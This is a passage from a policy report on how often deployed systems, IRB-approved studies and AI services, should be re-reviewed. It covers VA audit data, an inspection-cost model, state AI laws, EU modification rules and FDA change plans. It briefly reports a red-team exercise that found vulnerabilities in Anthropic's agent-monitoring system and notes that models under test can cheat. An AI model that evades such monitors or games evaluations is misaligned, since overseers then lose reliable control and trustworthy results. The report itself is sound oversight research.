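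The figures do cast doubt on the objection that a yearly confirmation would use up all the time saved. Investigators must provide more information in Ohio State's report than in the confirmation the departments had proposed, and the report still reduced screening time by 70%. According to Meadows, the "vast majority" of other universities in the Big Ten, a group of large and mainly public institutions, also chose to keep some kind of annual check-in with investigators after the federal government stopped requiring one.

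Ohio State compared the two systems over three years, measuring staff time and the burden on investigators but not whether subjects were less safe. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, says that before 2018 researchers did not know how to measure the protection of subjects. If so, Ohio State could hardly have measured safety at the time, and none of the early trials could have shown that longer approvals or shorter forms were safe.

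### What happened at the veterans' hospitals

The best evidence on the effects of the change comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose auditors were already recording lapses in approval. Tsan analysed results from 107 to 109 VA research facilities between 2016 and 2024. Compliance officers audited protocols every three years and checked consent documents every year, so the data don't depend only on what investigators chose to report.

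Each year of data runs from June to the following May. The figures for 2016 to 2018 therefore predate the compliance date, those for 2019 cover time before and after it, and those from 2020 onwards come after it. The share of active protocols under the revised rule grew from 28.7% in 2020 to 77.0% in 2024.

The workload fell sharply. The share of VA-audited protocols that needed continuing review dropped from 83.2% in 2016 to 46.9% in 2024. Exempt protocols rose from 6.1% of all active protocols to 21.9%. The two changes overlap, because exempt studies don't need continuing review. If the audited protocols had the same mix as the active ones, new exemptions could account for up to 16 points of the 36-point fall in continuing review.

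Tsan then looked at five measures of how well the hospitals protected subjects. Two showed no significant trend and three worsened. The table gives the figures for the first year, the last year before the rule applied, the first full year of the pandemic and the latest year.

| Measure | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 | Trend, 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, unanticipated harm related to the research (events per protocol audited) | 15 in 3,801 (0.39%) | 39 in 3,564 (1.09%) | 13 in 3,540 (0.37%) | 25 in 3,201 (0.78%) | Not significant |
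| Research done without IRB approval | 0 of 3,801 | 0 of 3,564 | 0 of 3,540 | 0 of 3,201 | Not significant |
| Required consent not obtained | 29 of 89,024 (0.03%) | 85 of 82,849 (0.10%) | 138 of 35,323 (0.39%) | 84 of 71,724 (0.12%) | Worse |
| Required permission to use health information not obtained | 486 of 86,109 (0.56%) | 518 of 78,372 (0.66%) | 477 of 33,356 (1.43%) | 562 of 66,185 (0.85%) | Worse |
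| Work continued during a lapse in approval | 0 of 3,162 | 3 of 3,035 | 0 of 2,205 | 2 of 1,501 (0.13%) | Worse |

The only case of research without approval occurred in 2023. "Consent not obtained" covers missing forms and forms that the subject or a legal representative had not signed. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, separately requires permission to use health information.

Tsan reports that missing consent rose by 300% but remained rare. In 2024 the auditors found it in about one case in 850. Missing permission to use health information was roughly seven times as common.

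Tsan concluded that the revised rule was largely responsible for the deterioration in all three measures. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Tsan wrote that the rule had "impaired" the protection of subjects. In the version that passed peer review in March, Tsan used the more cautious "appeared to impair" in the summary but still described the rule as the cause in the discussion.

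### Did the rule cause the deterioration?

The timing of the increase in missing consent fits poorly with the rule change. Most of the increase came between 2017 and 2018, when the rate rose from 0.04% to 0.10%. The 2018 figures end in May, almost eight months before anyone had to comply with the revised rule. From 2018 to 2024 the rate rose only slightly, to 0.12%. In 2022, when 61% of protocols were under the revised rule, it was 0.06%, well below the last figure from before the change.

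The 300% figure is so high in large part because it starts from 2016, the year with the lowest rate of the nine. Combining the years gives a steadier comparison. Auditors found consent missing in 0.06% of cases over the three years before the rule and in 0.13% over the five years after the transition. Without 2021, the later figure drops to 0.09%. The remaining increase is much smaller, and the rate had already reached that level before the rule applied.

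The figures for health information are harder to dismiss, because the rate was higher in every year from 2020 onwards than in any year from 2016 to 2018. It averaged 0.63% before the rule and 0.96% afterwards, or 0.89% excluding 2021. Something seems to have become worse at the VA hospitals, and the change lasted beyond the worst of the pandemic.

The loss of annual review was not necessarily the reason. Boards didn't normally use annual review to check whether each person had signed a consent form. The VA's compliance officers did that, and they continued after 2019. Annual review may still have helped, though much less directly, by prompting investigators to keep their paperwork in order.

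Tsan's own explanation is different. The rule made many changes at once, including to the content of consent forms, the categories of exempt research and the use of a single IRB for studies at several sites. Tsan suggests that the difficulty and confusion of introducing them, together with the pandemic, distracted institutions from protecting subjects. If so, the hospitals might have had the same trouble with a complicated reform that kept annual review.

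In an earlier analysis with Van Hook, which ran to 2021, Tsan attributed the deterioration mainly to the pandemic. By then, four of 16 measures had improved, four had worsened and eight had not changed. Tsan later changed his mind because the problems continued after 2022. This is a reasonable argument that the pandemic was not the only cause, but other things can change in a hospital system over nine years, such as its staff or the kinds of study it runs. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the rule.

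The evidence on work during lapses is weaker still. There were three cases in the three years before the rule and nine in the five years after the transition, among a similar total number of protocols. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. Tsan tested for a trend across all nine years and found a significant one, but with so few cases, one or two more or fewer could change that result.

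This measure also leaves out the studies that the rule freed from continuing review, since they cannot have a lapse in it. All the cases after 2019 therefore came from studies that still had to be reviewed. As low-risk studies dropped out, the remainder probably contained a higher proportion of complicated trials, which could have raised the rate even if investigators behaved as before.

The rate of serious harm is the most reassuring figure, but it should be read with the same caution. It was 0.61% over the three years before the rule and 0.56% over the five years after the transition. The yearly total varies widely, though, and in 2018 it was three times that for 2017. Low-risk studies rarely cause serious harm, so most of these events presumably came from riskier trials that boards still review every year. An increase among the studies released from annual review could easily go unnoticed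 in the total.

The VA's records may allow a better test. Every year since 2020, the hospitals have run some protocols under the old rule and some under the new one. Comparing rates of missing consent between the two groups within the same hospital and year would remove the effect of the pandemic and most changes in staffing. Studies under the old rule are older, so the comparison should be limited to studies of similar risk and to people who enrolled in the same period. Tsan's paper gives only combined figures.

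The VA results therefore contain no evidence that dropping annual review harmed anyone, but they can't establish that it was safe. They also come from a system with unusually thorough auditing. At a university with no compliance officers checking signatures, the annual review may have been the only regular contact between the board and a low-risk study. Ending it there could have quite different effects, which would be harder to detect.

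### The FDA has kept annual review

The FDA has its own regulations for studies of drugs, medical devices and other products it oversees, and it did not drop annual review when the other agencies did. Morgan Lewis (2019), a law firm, wrote at the time that the FDA would continue to require it and planned to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule later. A federally funded study of an FDA-regulated product has to satisfy both sets of rules, so it can need a yearly review even when the Common Rule alone would not require one.

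Congress had told HHS in 2016 to remove differences between the two systems as far as possible. In September 2022, the FDA proposed a rule on IRBs and informed consent for that purpose. It had not made the rule final as of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late October 2026, the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed no FDA rule on IRBs or human subjects awaiting White House review. The FDA may still have been working on one at an earlier stage, but its requirement for annual review was still in place four years after the proposal.

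HHS is planning to revise the Common Rule again. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from the APLU, an association of public universities, lists a forthcoming proposal on exemptions and IRB oversight. Gill (2026) strongly criticises the plan in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* and quotes the department as wanting to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities". HHS had not published the proposal when Gill wrote in September, so it was unclear whether it would end annual review for more studies.

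## Choosing the interval for scheduled review

IRBs reviewed most studies once a year because the regulation set a year as the maximum interval. Nobody derived that interval from what the reviews cost or how much harm they prevented. For an AI system, reviewers can use a simple model from inspection planning to derive the interval from these two quantities.

### A simple inspection model

Suppose hidden problems arise at random in a deployed system, at an average rate of λ a year. Each problem costs h a year until someone finds it. Reviews take place every T years and cost c each. A review finds any given problem with probability p, and for now we assume that only reviews find problems.

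A problem can start at any point between two reviews, so on average it continues for half an interval, T/2, before the next one. Each review that misses it adds another full interval. If each review has probability p of finding the problem, it takes 1/p reviews on average to find it, which adds 1/p − 1 full intervals to the half. The average delay is therefore T(1/p − 1/2).

Multiplying the delay by λ and h gives the yearly harm, and the reviews themselves cost c/T a year:

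yearly cost = c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2)

A longer interval saves money on reviews but lets problems run for longer. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

best T = √(c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)))

Suppose a review of a hypothetical AI service costs $50,000, a hidden problem arises once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and each problem does $1 million of harm a year. If reviews find every problem (p = 1), the best interval is about 5.4 months. The yearly cost is then about $224,000, half from reviews and half from harm.

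Because of the square root, the harm must be 16 times as large to justify four times as many reviews. In this example, a yearly review would be best if each problem did $200,000 of harm a year, and a quarterly review would be best if each did $3.2 million.

Few organisations know λ or h for their systems, but rough estimates are good enough because the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. Reviewing at half or twice the best interval raises the yearly cost by only 25%.

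### Frequent reviews don't make up for weak ones

If each review finds a problem only a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), the best interval falls to about two months and the yearly cost rises to about $592,000. If the organisation held no reviews and users found each problem after a year, the harm would cost $500,000.

That comparison slightly understates the value of the reviews, since users would presumably keep finding problems that the reviews missed. If users found each of those problems within a year, the best schedule would be about two weak reviews a year, at a total cost of around $483,000. The organisation would spend $100,000 a year on reviews and end up $17,000 better off.

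Deeper reviews would be a better use of the money. Again leaving users aside, a review that missed nothing could cost $350,000, seven times as much as the weak one, before the yearly total reached the same $592,000. At that price, it would take place about every 14 months.

The formula also overstates how much weak reviews find, because it treats each one as an independent chance to find the problem. On that assumption, four reviews with a 25% chance each would find 68% of problems. But an IRB that believed the surgeon's figure of 37 implants at one review would probably have believed it at all four. If the file leaves out a problem, p is zero no matter how often reviews take place.

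An organisation can estimate p by planting known faults. If it hides 20 faults in a test copy of the system and its records, and the reviewers find five, p is about 25% for faults of that kind. It may well be lower for faults that nobody thought to plant.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hosted an early trial of deeper review in March 2026. One employee of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, spent three weeks there attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The trial doesn't provide a value for p, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remained. But three weeks of one person's time is a small commitment for a large developer, and an annual check of the paperwork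 would probably not have found the same faults.

### How much the speed of AI matters

The usual argument for short intervals is that AI improves quickly. METR measures this improvement by a model's "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow roughly tenfold in a year and 1.8-fold in a quarter.

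The growth rate of AI time horizons seems better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

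However, a tenfold rise in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons probably vary greatly between fields. A hospital therefore can't use the trend to predict how well its voice agent will sort cancer patients' calls next year.

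More importantly, the trend is a comparison of each new model with earlier ones. A hospital that runs one fixed snapshot for a year has the same model throughout, however fast the newest models improve.

The trend matters much more if the hospital connects to an alias and receives each new model automatically. A service approved in January could be running a far more capable model a year later, with abilities nobody considered at approval. A system can also gain such abilities when staff let an old model pass work to newer tools. Even an unchanged system may face stronger attackers. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

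In the formula, all of these would raise λ, the rate at which hidden problems arise. If λ rose tenfold, the best interval would fall to a little under a third, or from 5.4 months to 1.7 in the example with perfect reviews. But there is no evidence that hidden problems increase in proportion to time horizons, and a better model may well make fewer mistakes. The speed of AI progress is therefore a good reason to shorten the interval for a system that upgrades itself, but a weak one for a system that stays on a snapshot and has little contact with outsiders.

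The time needed for testing also limits how short the interval can be. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check whether the model cheated. A reviewer who needed two weeks of testing every month would spend about half the year on it. If the provider released new models often, some results would also describe a version that was no longer in use.

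### The calendars in AI law

State lawmakers have mostly chosen quarterly and annual intervals. California's SB 53, which has applied to the most advanced "frontier" models since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to review it every year. The law also calls for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same two intervals.

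Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). They must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

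| Law | Duty with a date | Who does the checking | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Quarterly summary of internal-use risks; yearly framework review | The developer | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Quarterly summary of internal-use risks; yearly framework review | The developer | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly framework review | The developer | 1 January 2027 |
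| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of compliance with the framework rules | An independent auditor | 1 January 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audit of a hiring tool within the past year | An independent auditor | Enforced from 5 July 2023 |

The three state laws regulate paperwork about AI systems more than the systems themselves. An Illinois auditor will report on whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks, how good its internal controls are and how it could improve. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model should stay in use. A developer that committed to only light testing in its framework could pass the audit by doing only that, provided the framework met the law's requirements. None of these duties is a re-review, though a careful audit could give someone grounds for one.

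Developers can redact the auditor's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so the public may not see everything the auditor finds. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois emergency management agency will also publish its own yearly report from 1 January 2029. Good evidence on whether the audits work is therefore some years away.

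It is also unclear how well anyone can check what developers report in California. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies can test their claims. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, however, Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They also found that neither law defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reporting dates. A developer could give a model new capabilities the day after submitting its quarterly summary, and the state might not hear about them for three months unless another duty applied.

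The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, sets an even looser schedule. Kwon and Casper note that it provides for annual updates to Congress but treats deployment as a single event.

None of the state laws adjusts its review intervals according to risk, although the old rule for IRBs did, at least formally. A fixed interval is easier to enforce, but it puts a developer with one low-risk product on the same schedule as one that releases a new model every few weeks.

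### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is the best test so far of a yearly review deadline for AI. It applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people for jobs and promotions. Employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

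The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a new measurement every year but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law.

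Researchers have found few audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 13 separate audit reports. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits, after a longer search that took hundreds of hours. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

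The gap does not show that most large companies broke the law. Some may not use automated scoring in New York, and employers have wide latitude to decide that their software falls outside the legal definition. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer has ignored the law or is exempt from it.

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. But 20% had missing information, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that missing data on sex and race could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex and the tool selected five of them. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, compared with 50% of men, so the true ratio is 0.6. Repeating the audit every year would not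 reveal the lower ratio unless the employer also collected better data.

Yearly audits can show whether a tool is becoming fairer only if earlier reports remain available. As the second round came in, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors were often posting the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier report. The researchers had to save permanent copies themselves. A regulator could avoid the problem cheaply by keeping every report in one public archive.

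Enforcement was weaker still. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of them never reached the department.

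The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to a vendor's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. If all 17 were genuine and included the one the department found, the department had caught about 6% of them. At that rate, more frequent checks of the same kind would have achieved little. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

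The city's experience is weak evidence against yearly audits, because the city never properly enforced the yearly deadline. It does show the weakness of setting a deadline and relying on complaints to enforce it. A rejected applicant has little reason to look for an employer's bias audit, and may not know that the law requires one.

### The case for and against a calendar

The main advantage of scheduled review is that it takes place whether or not anyone has noticed a problem or is willing to admit one. Reviews triggered by a modification or incident usually depend on someone reporting it, and that person may have reasons to stay quiet.

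Scheduled reviews can also catch slow decline. Suppose the triage line's accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month. A rule that compares each month with the one before would never trigger a review, but a reviewer who compares this year's calls with the original pilot would find a drop of six points. The same comparison can reveal the combined effect of many small changes.

A drawback of scheduled review is that the deployer knows the date and can clear its backlog of complaints beforehand or put off a risky update until the following week. Some of this preparation is welcome, since clearing the complaints helps the people who made them. The reviewer can make the rest harder by choosing which dates to sample call records from, because past calls are harder to improve than a demonstration, which the deployer can rehearse. An unannounced check would also help.

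The other drawback is that problems can go undetected between review dates. Even if a yearly review catches every problem present, one in 12 will have lasted more than 11 months, assuming problems arise evenly through the year and nothing else reveals them.

Charnock and colleagues would largely eliminate the time between reviews at the biggest AI developers. They recommend that independent evaluators work inside these companies continuously, with much the same access as employees, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Serious incidents and material changes would prompt separate investigations. They accept periodic visits only as a temporary substitute. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement.

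Giving on-site evaluators continuous access makes sense for a company that changes its most powerful systems every week. It would be far too expensive for a hospital with one voice agent, and evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may become reluctant to criticise them. Continuous access is also only monitoring until someone uses the findings in a re-review. The quarterly report would be a sensible time to do that, so even the most intensive proposal benefits from a few fixed dates.

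### When a date is missed

Any schedule needs a rule for late reviews. One option is for the approval to expire and the system to stop, as research on human subjects had to when its approval lapsed. The other is to keep the system running while someone finishes the review.

Under Local Law 144, an employer must stop using a hiring tool once its latest audit is more than a year old. Illinois bars a developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but DLA Piper's account mentions no such bar for a developer that misses its yearly audit. The likely penalty for a missed audit is a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer could easily afford either fine and might prefer it to an embarrassing audit report.

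When approval expires without a new review, people who want to keep using a system have a strong reason to get the review done. Expiry seems to have prevented nearly all unauthorised work at the veterans' hospitals, but auditors there were checking for such work. New York City's employers faced an equally strict rule, but hardly anyone checked whether they complied, and nobody knows how many stopped using their tools on time.

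Stopping a system when its approval expires can also do harm. If the approval for Duke's voice agent expired overnight because the committee had not met, the pilot's results suggest that triage nurses could face almost three times as many direct calls. Cancer patients would then wait longer for advice. Fear of this might also push the committee to approve the agent without reading the file. Stopping a hiring tool would usually do less harm, because staff can go back to reading applications themselves.

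The inspection model can be used to estimate roughly when to switch off a system whose review is overdue. In the example with perfect reviews every 5.4 months, a review that is one month late allows about $20,000 of extra harm on average, so switching off a service worth $100,000 a month to avoid that harm would be a mistake. But undiscovered problems accumulate, so the expected monthly harm grows as the delay continues. After two years without a review, it would be about $85,000, and the organisation would also have good reason to doubt its original estimates.

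A short grace period, after which approval expires automatically, suits most systems. Someone outside the team that runs the system should have to approve the extension and record the reason. During the grace period, the provider should make no upgrades except urgent repairs. A hospital that depends on the system also needs a tested way of working without it, such as a rota of extra nurses. There is little need for a grace period where stopping the system causes little disruption and errors are hard to see, as with hiring software.

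## Review when the deployed system is modified

An AI system can change many times between scheduled reviews. A service such as Duke's triage line has at least seven parts that could change, and the hospital may control only three of them: the system prompt, the retrieval sources and the tools. The changes in the table are hypothetical.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on callers |
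|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The provider retrains the model | Answers change on all kinds of call |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The hospital tells the agent to keep calls short | The agent asks fewer follow-up questions |
| Safety classifier (a filter on questions or answers) | The provider tightens its filter on drug questions | The agent refuses to discuss a side effect |
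| Retrieval sources (documents the system looks up) | The hospital replaces its advice on fevers | The agent sends patients to a nurse at a different temperature |
| Tools | The hospital connects the agent to its booking system | A misheard name cancels someone's appointment |
| Routing | The provider sends simple-looking requests to a cheaper model | A badly described emergency goes to the weaker model |
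| Computing budget | The provider cuts the time the model spends on each answer | The agent makes more mistakes on complicated cases |

The simplest rule would be to re-review the service after every change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* comes close to this, arguing that assessors should look again whenever a new model version goes into use or the surrounding technology changes. Similarly, investigators need an IRB's approval before changing a study. But a study may change a few times a year, while a software team can change a system several times a week. If each change required a full assessment, providers would have a reason to delay repairs, including security fixes. Most rules therefore try to pick out the changes that matter. According to Abraham and Bucknall, these rules concentrate on the model itself (the first row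 of the table), although many changes happen elsewhere.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must first carry out a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. If the system is substantially modified, the Act treats it as a new system that needs a new assessment.

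*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, explains the definition of a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. In principle, a change to any of the seven parts could qualify. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples.

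CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge current staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably substantial. CERRE treats other changes as much harder to classify, although any of them could change who gets an interview. The retailer might lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings page, or retrain the system regularly on the latest applications. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

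If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. For hiring software, providers normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A company that only meant to adjust a product could therefore end up certifying its own adjustment, with no outside check. For the new assessment, however, the EU's general guide to product rules does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected.

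The exception for planned changes matters most for systems that keep learning in use. It applies only if the provider determined and assessed the changes at the start. For example, a hiring system could keep adjusting its rankings in response to recruiters' feedback, as long as it stayed within limits the provider had already assessed.

This gives providers a reason to define the first assessment broadly, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. For example, a provider could say it foresees "improvements to the model", which would cover almost any change. Whether regulators accept such wording will depend on how strictly they interpret the requirement to assess changes in advance.

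The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from their original start date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

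Modification will also determine whether the duties apply to many older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. The supplier of an old hiring tool will therefore have a good reason to describe its updates as minor.

### Measuring a modification by computing power

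Many AI services are built on another company's general-purpose model. Separate EU rules have applied to these models since August 2025, and a company that modifies such a model may take on some of the original provider's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

The European Commission considers a company that modifies a model to be the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most powerful models). As an indication, it checks whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, for example, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure,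 it uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, falls below the threshold. A company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the model carries systemic risk, in which case the company has heavier duties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

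The training compute used to modify a system is a poor guide to how much its behaviour will change, although a company can estimate compute before starting work and the figure leaves little room for argument. Rewriting the system prompt, replacing a safety filter or connecting a new tool uses no training compute, and a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more willing to answer dangerous requests.

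The threshold also applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. Once a model's main training run has begun, the Commission treats all further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider can retrain it repeatedly without creating a new model under the guidelines. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, assess that risk continuously.

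An EU code of practice adds more specific triggers for models with systemic risk. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, developers that sign the code must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially. The code's examples include access to additional tools and more computing power for each answer, which the one-third threshold doesn't cover. But the developer decides whether a change has materially undermined its earlier safety case.

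California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave even more to the developer, which must write its own criteria for when a modified model requires new disclosures. Outsiders can criticise the published criteria, but a developer can still write them so that few modifications require new disclosures.

A more direct method would be to measure the modification's effects. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined ways to compare a modified model's abilities, or its answers to individual questions, with those of the original. Running the comparison on the whole service would also detect the effects of new prompts, filters and tools.

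### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to let developers update AI software without seeking approval each time. A medical device manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission. In December 2024, the agency finalised guidance on what a plan for AI software should contain.

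The manufacturer first describes the changes it expects to make. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, but "retrain on images from two more types of scanner" might be acceptable.

For each change, the manufacturer then writes a protocol describing what data it will collect, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. In the plan, the manufacturer also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and the combined effect of making all of them. The FDA reviews the whole plan before it authorises the device.

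When the manufacturer later wants to make one of the changes, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it and keep the results on file. Otherwise, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The manufacturer still needs to make a new submission for a significant change outside the plan and, in general, for a change to the plan itself, such as lowering a pass mark after a disappointing result. It also can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

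Caption Guidance is software that shows people how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it with a plan for future changes in February 2020, almost three years before the law specifically provided for such plans. The evidence included a study in which cardiologists judged pictures taken by eight nurses who used the software and were not ultrasound experts.

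If the plan allowed the maker to retrain the software on more scans to improve its guidance, the maker could release a new version that passed the agreed tests without going back to the FDA. The maker would need a new submission if it wanted the software to diagnose heart disease from the scans.

The main advantage of these plans is that the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the pass mark before the company spends money on a particular update. The main weakness is that nobody outside the company has to check the test results before the update goes out.

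Such plans also suit companies that control their own software. A hospital that uses a hosted model can't predict what the provider will change, but it could still write a modest plan. It might connect the triage line to a fixed snapshot of the model, test each new snapshot on recorded calls, and switch only if the new version caught every urgent call the old one had caught. This would work only if the hospital could tell which version it was using.

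### What outsiders can find out about updates

Abraham and Bucknall measured how much providers reveal about their hosted models. They scored nine companies that offer access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about matters such as version names, change notes and safety tests. They also scored seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run models from several developers, on four separate questions.

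One author scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to the services. The other audited the evidence for each score but did not rescore the companies, so the study can't show how closely two scorers would have agreed. This uncertainty affects the ranking, in which OpenAI came first with 23 points out of 37 and Meta last with eight. It has less effect on the questions where every company scored zero, because the researchers specifically searched for counterexamples to those results.

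All nine companies give their models versioned names, and seven publish figures from safety tests, but a customer usually can't match the figures to a specific version. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Customers can use dated snapshots, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results.

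Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model customers use.

None of the nine providers lets outsiders confirm that the system it is serving is the one it evaluated. When a service reports its version, customers cannot check that the report is accurate.

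The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. At that rate, a hospital with a yearly review would go through about six releases between reviews. DeepSeek listed these releases publicly, so a hospital that read the notes could have reviewed the system after each one. However, only two of the nine companies explicitly flag in such notes which changes affect safety.

The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service adds its own content filter to OpenAI's models by default. Hosts can store a model's weights less precisely to save computing power, which may affect the model's answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the precision it uses for each model.

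Replicate, another host, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change to the contents produces a new code. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, but the labels show that most providers could identify their versions much more reliably than they do now.

The study measured what companies disclose publicly, so a low score does not show that a company made careless changes or hid them. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate a contract that gives it notice of updates, and public documents would not reveal this. Smaller customers probably have to rely on what the provider publishes.

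### Three triggers and three duties

Abraham and Bucknall attach a different duty to each of the triggers they propose for capability, drift and components.

Under the proposed capability trigger, the provider would have to fully re-evaluate a model if its benchmark scores moved past a threshold, if it began to refuse significantly more or fewer requests in a fixed set of safety tests, or if it gained a dangerous ability.

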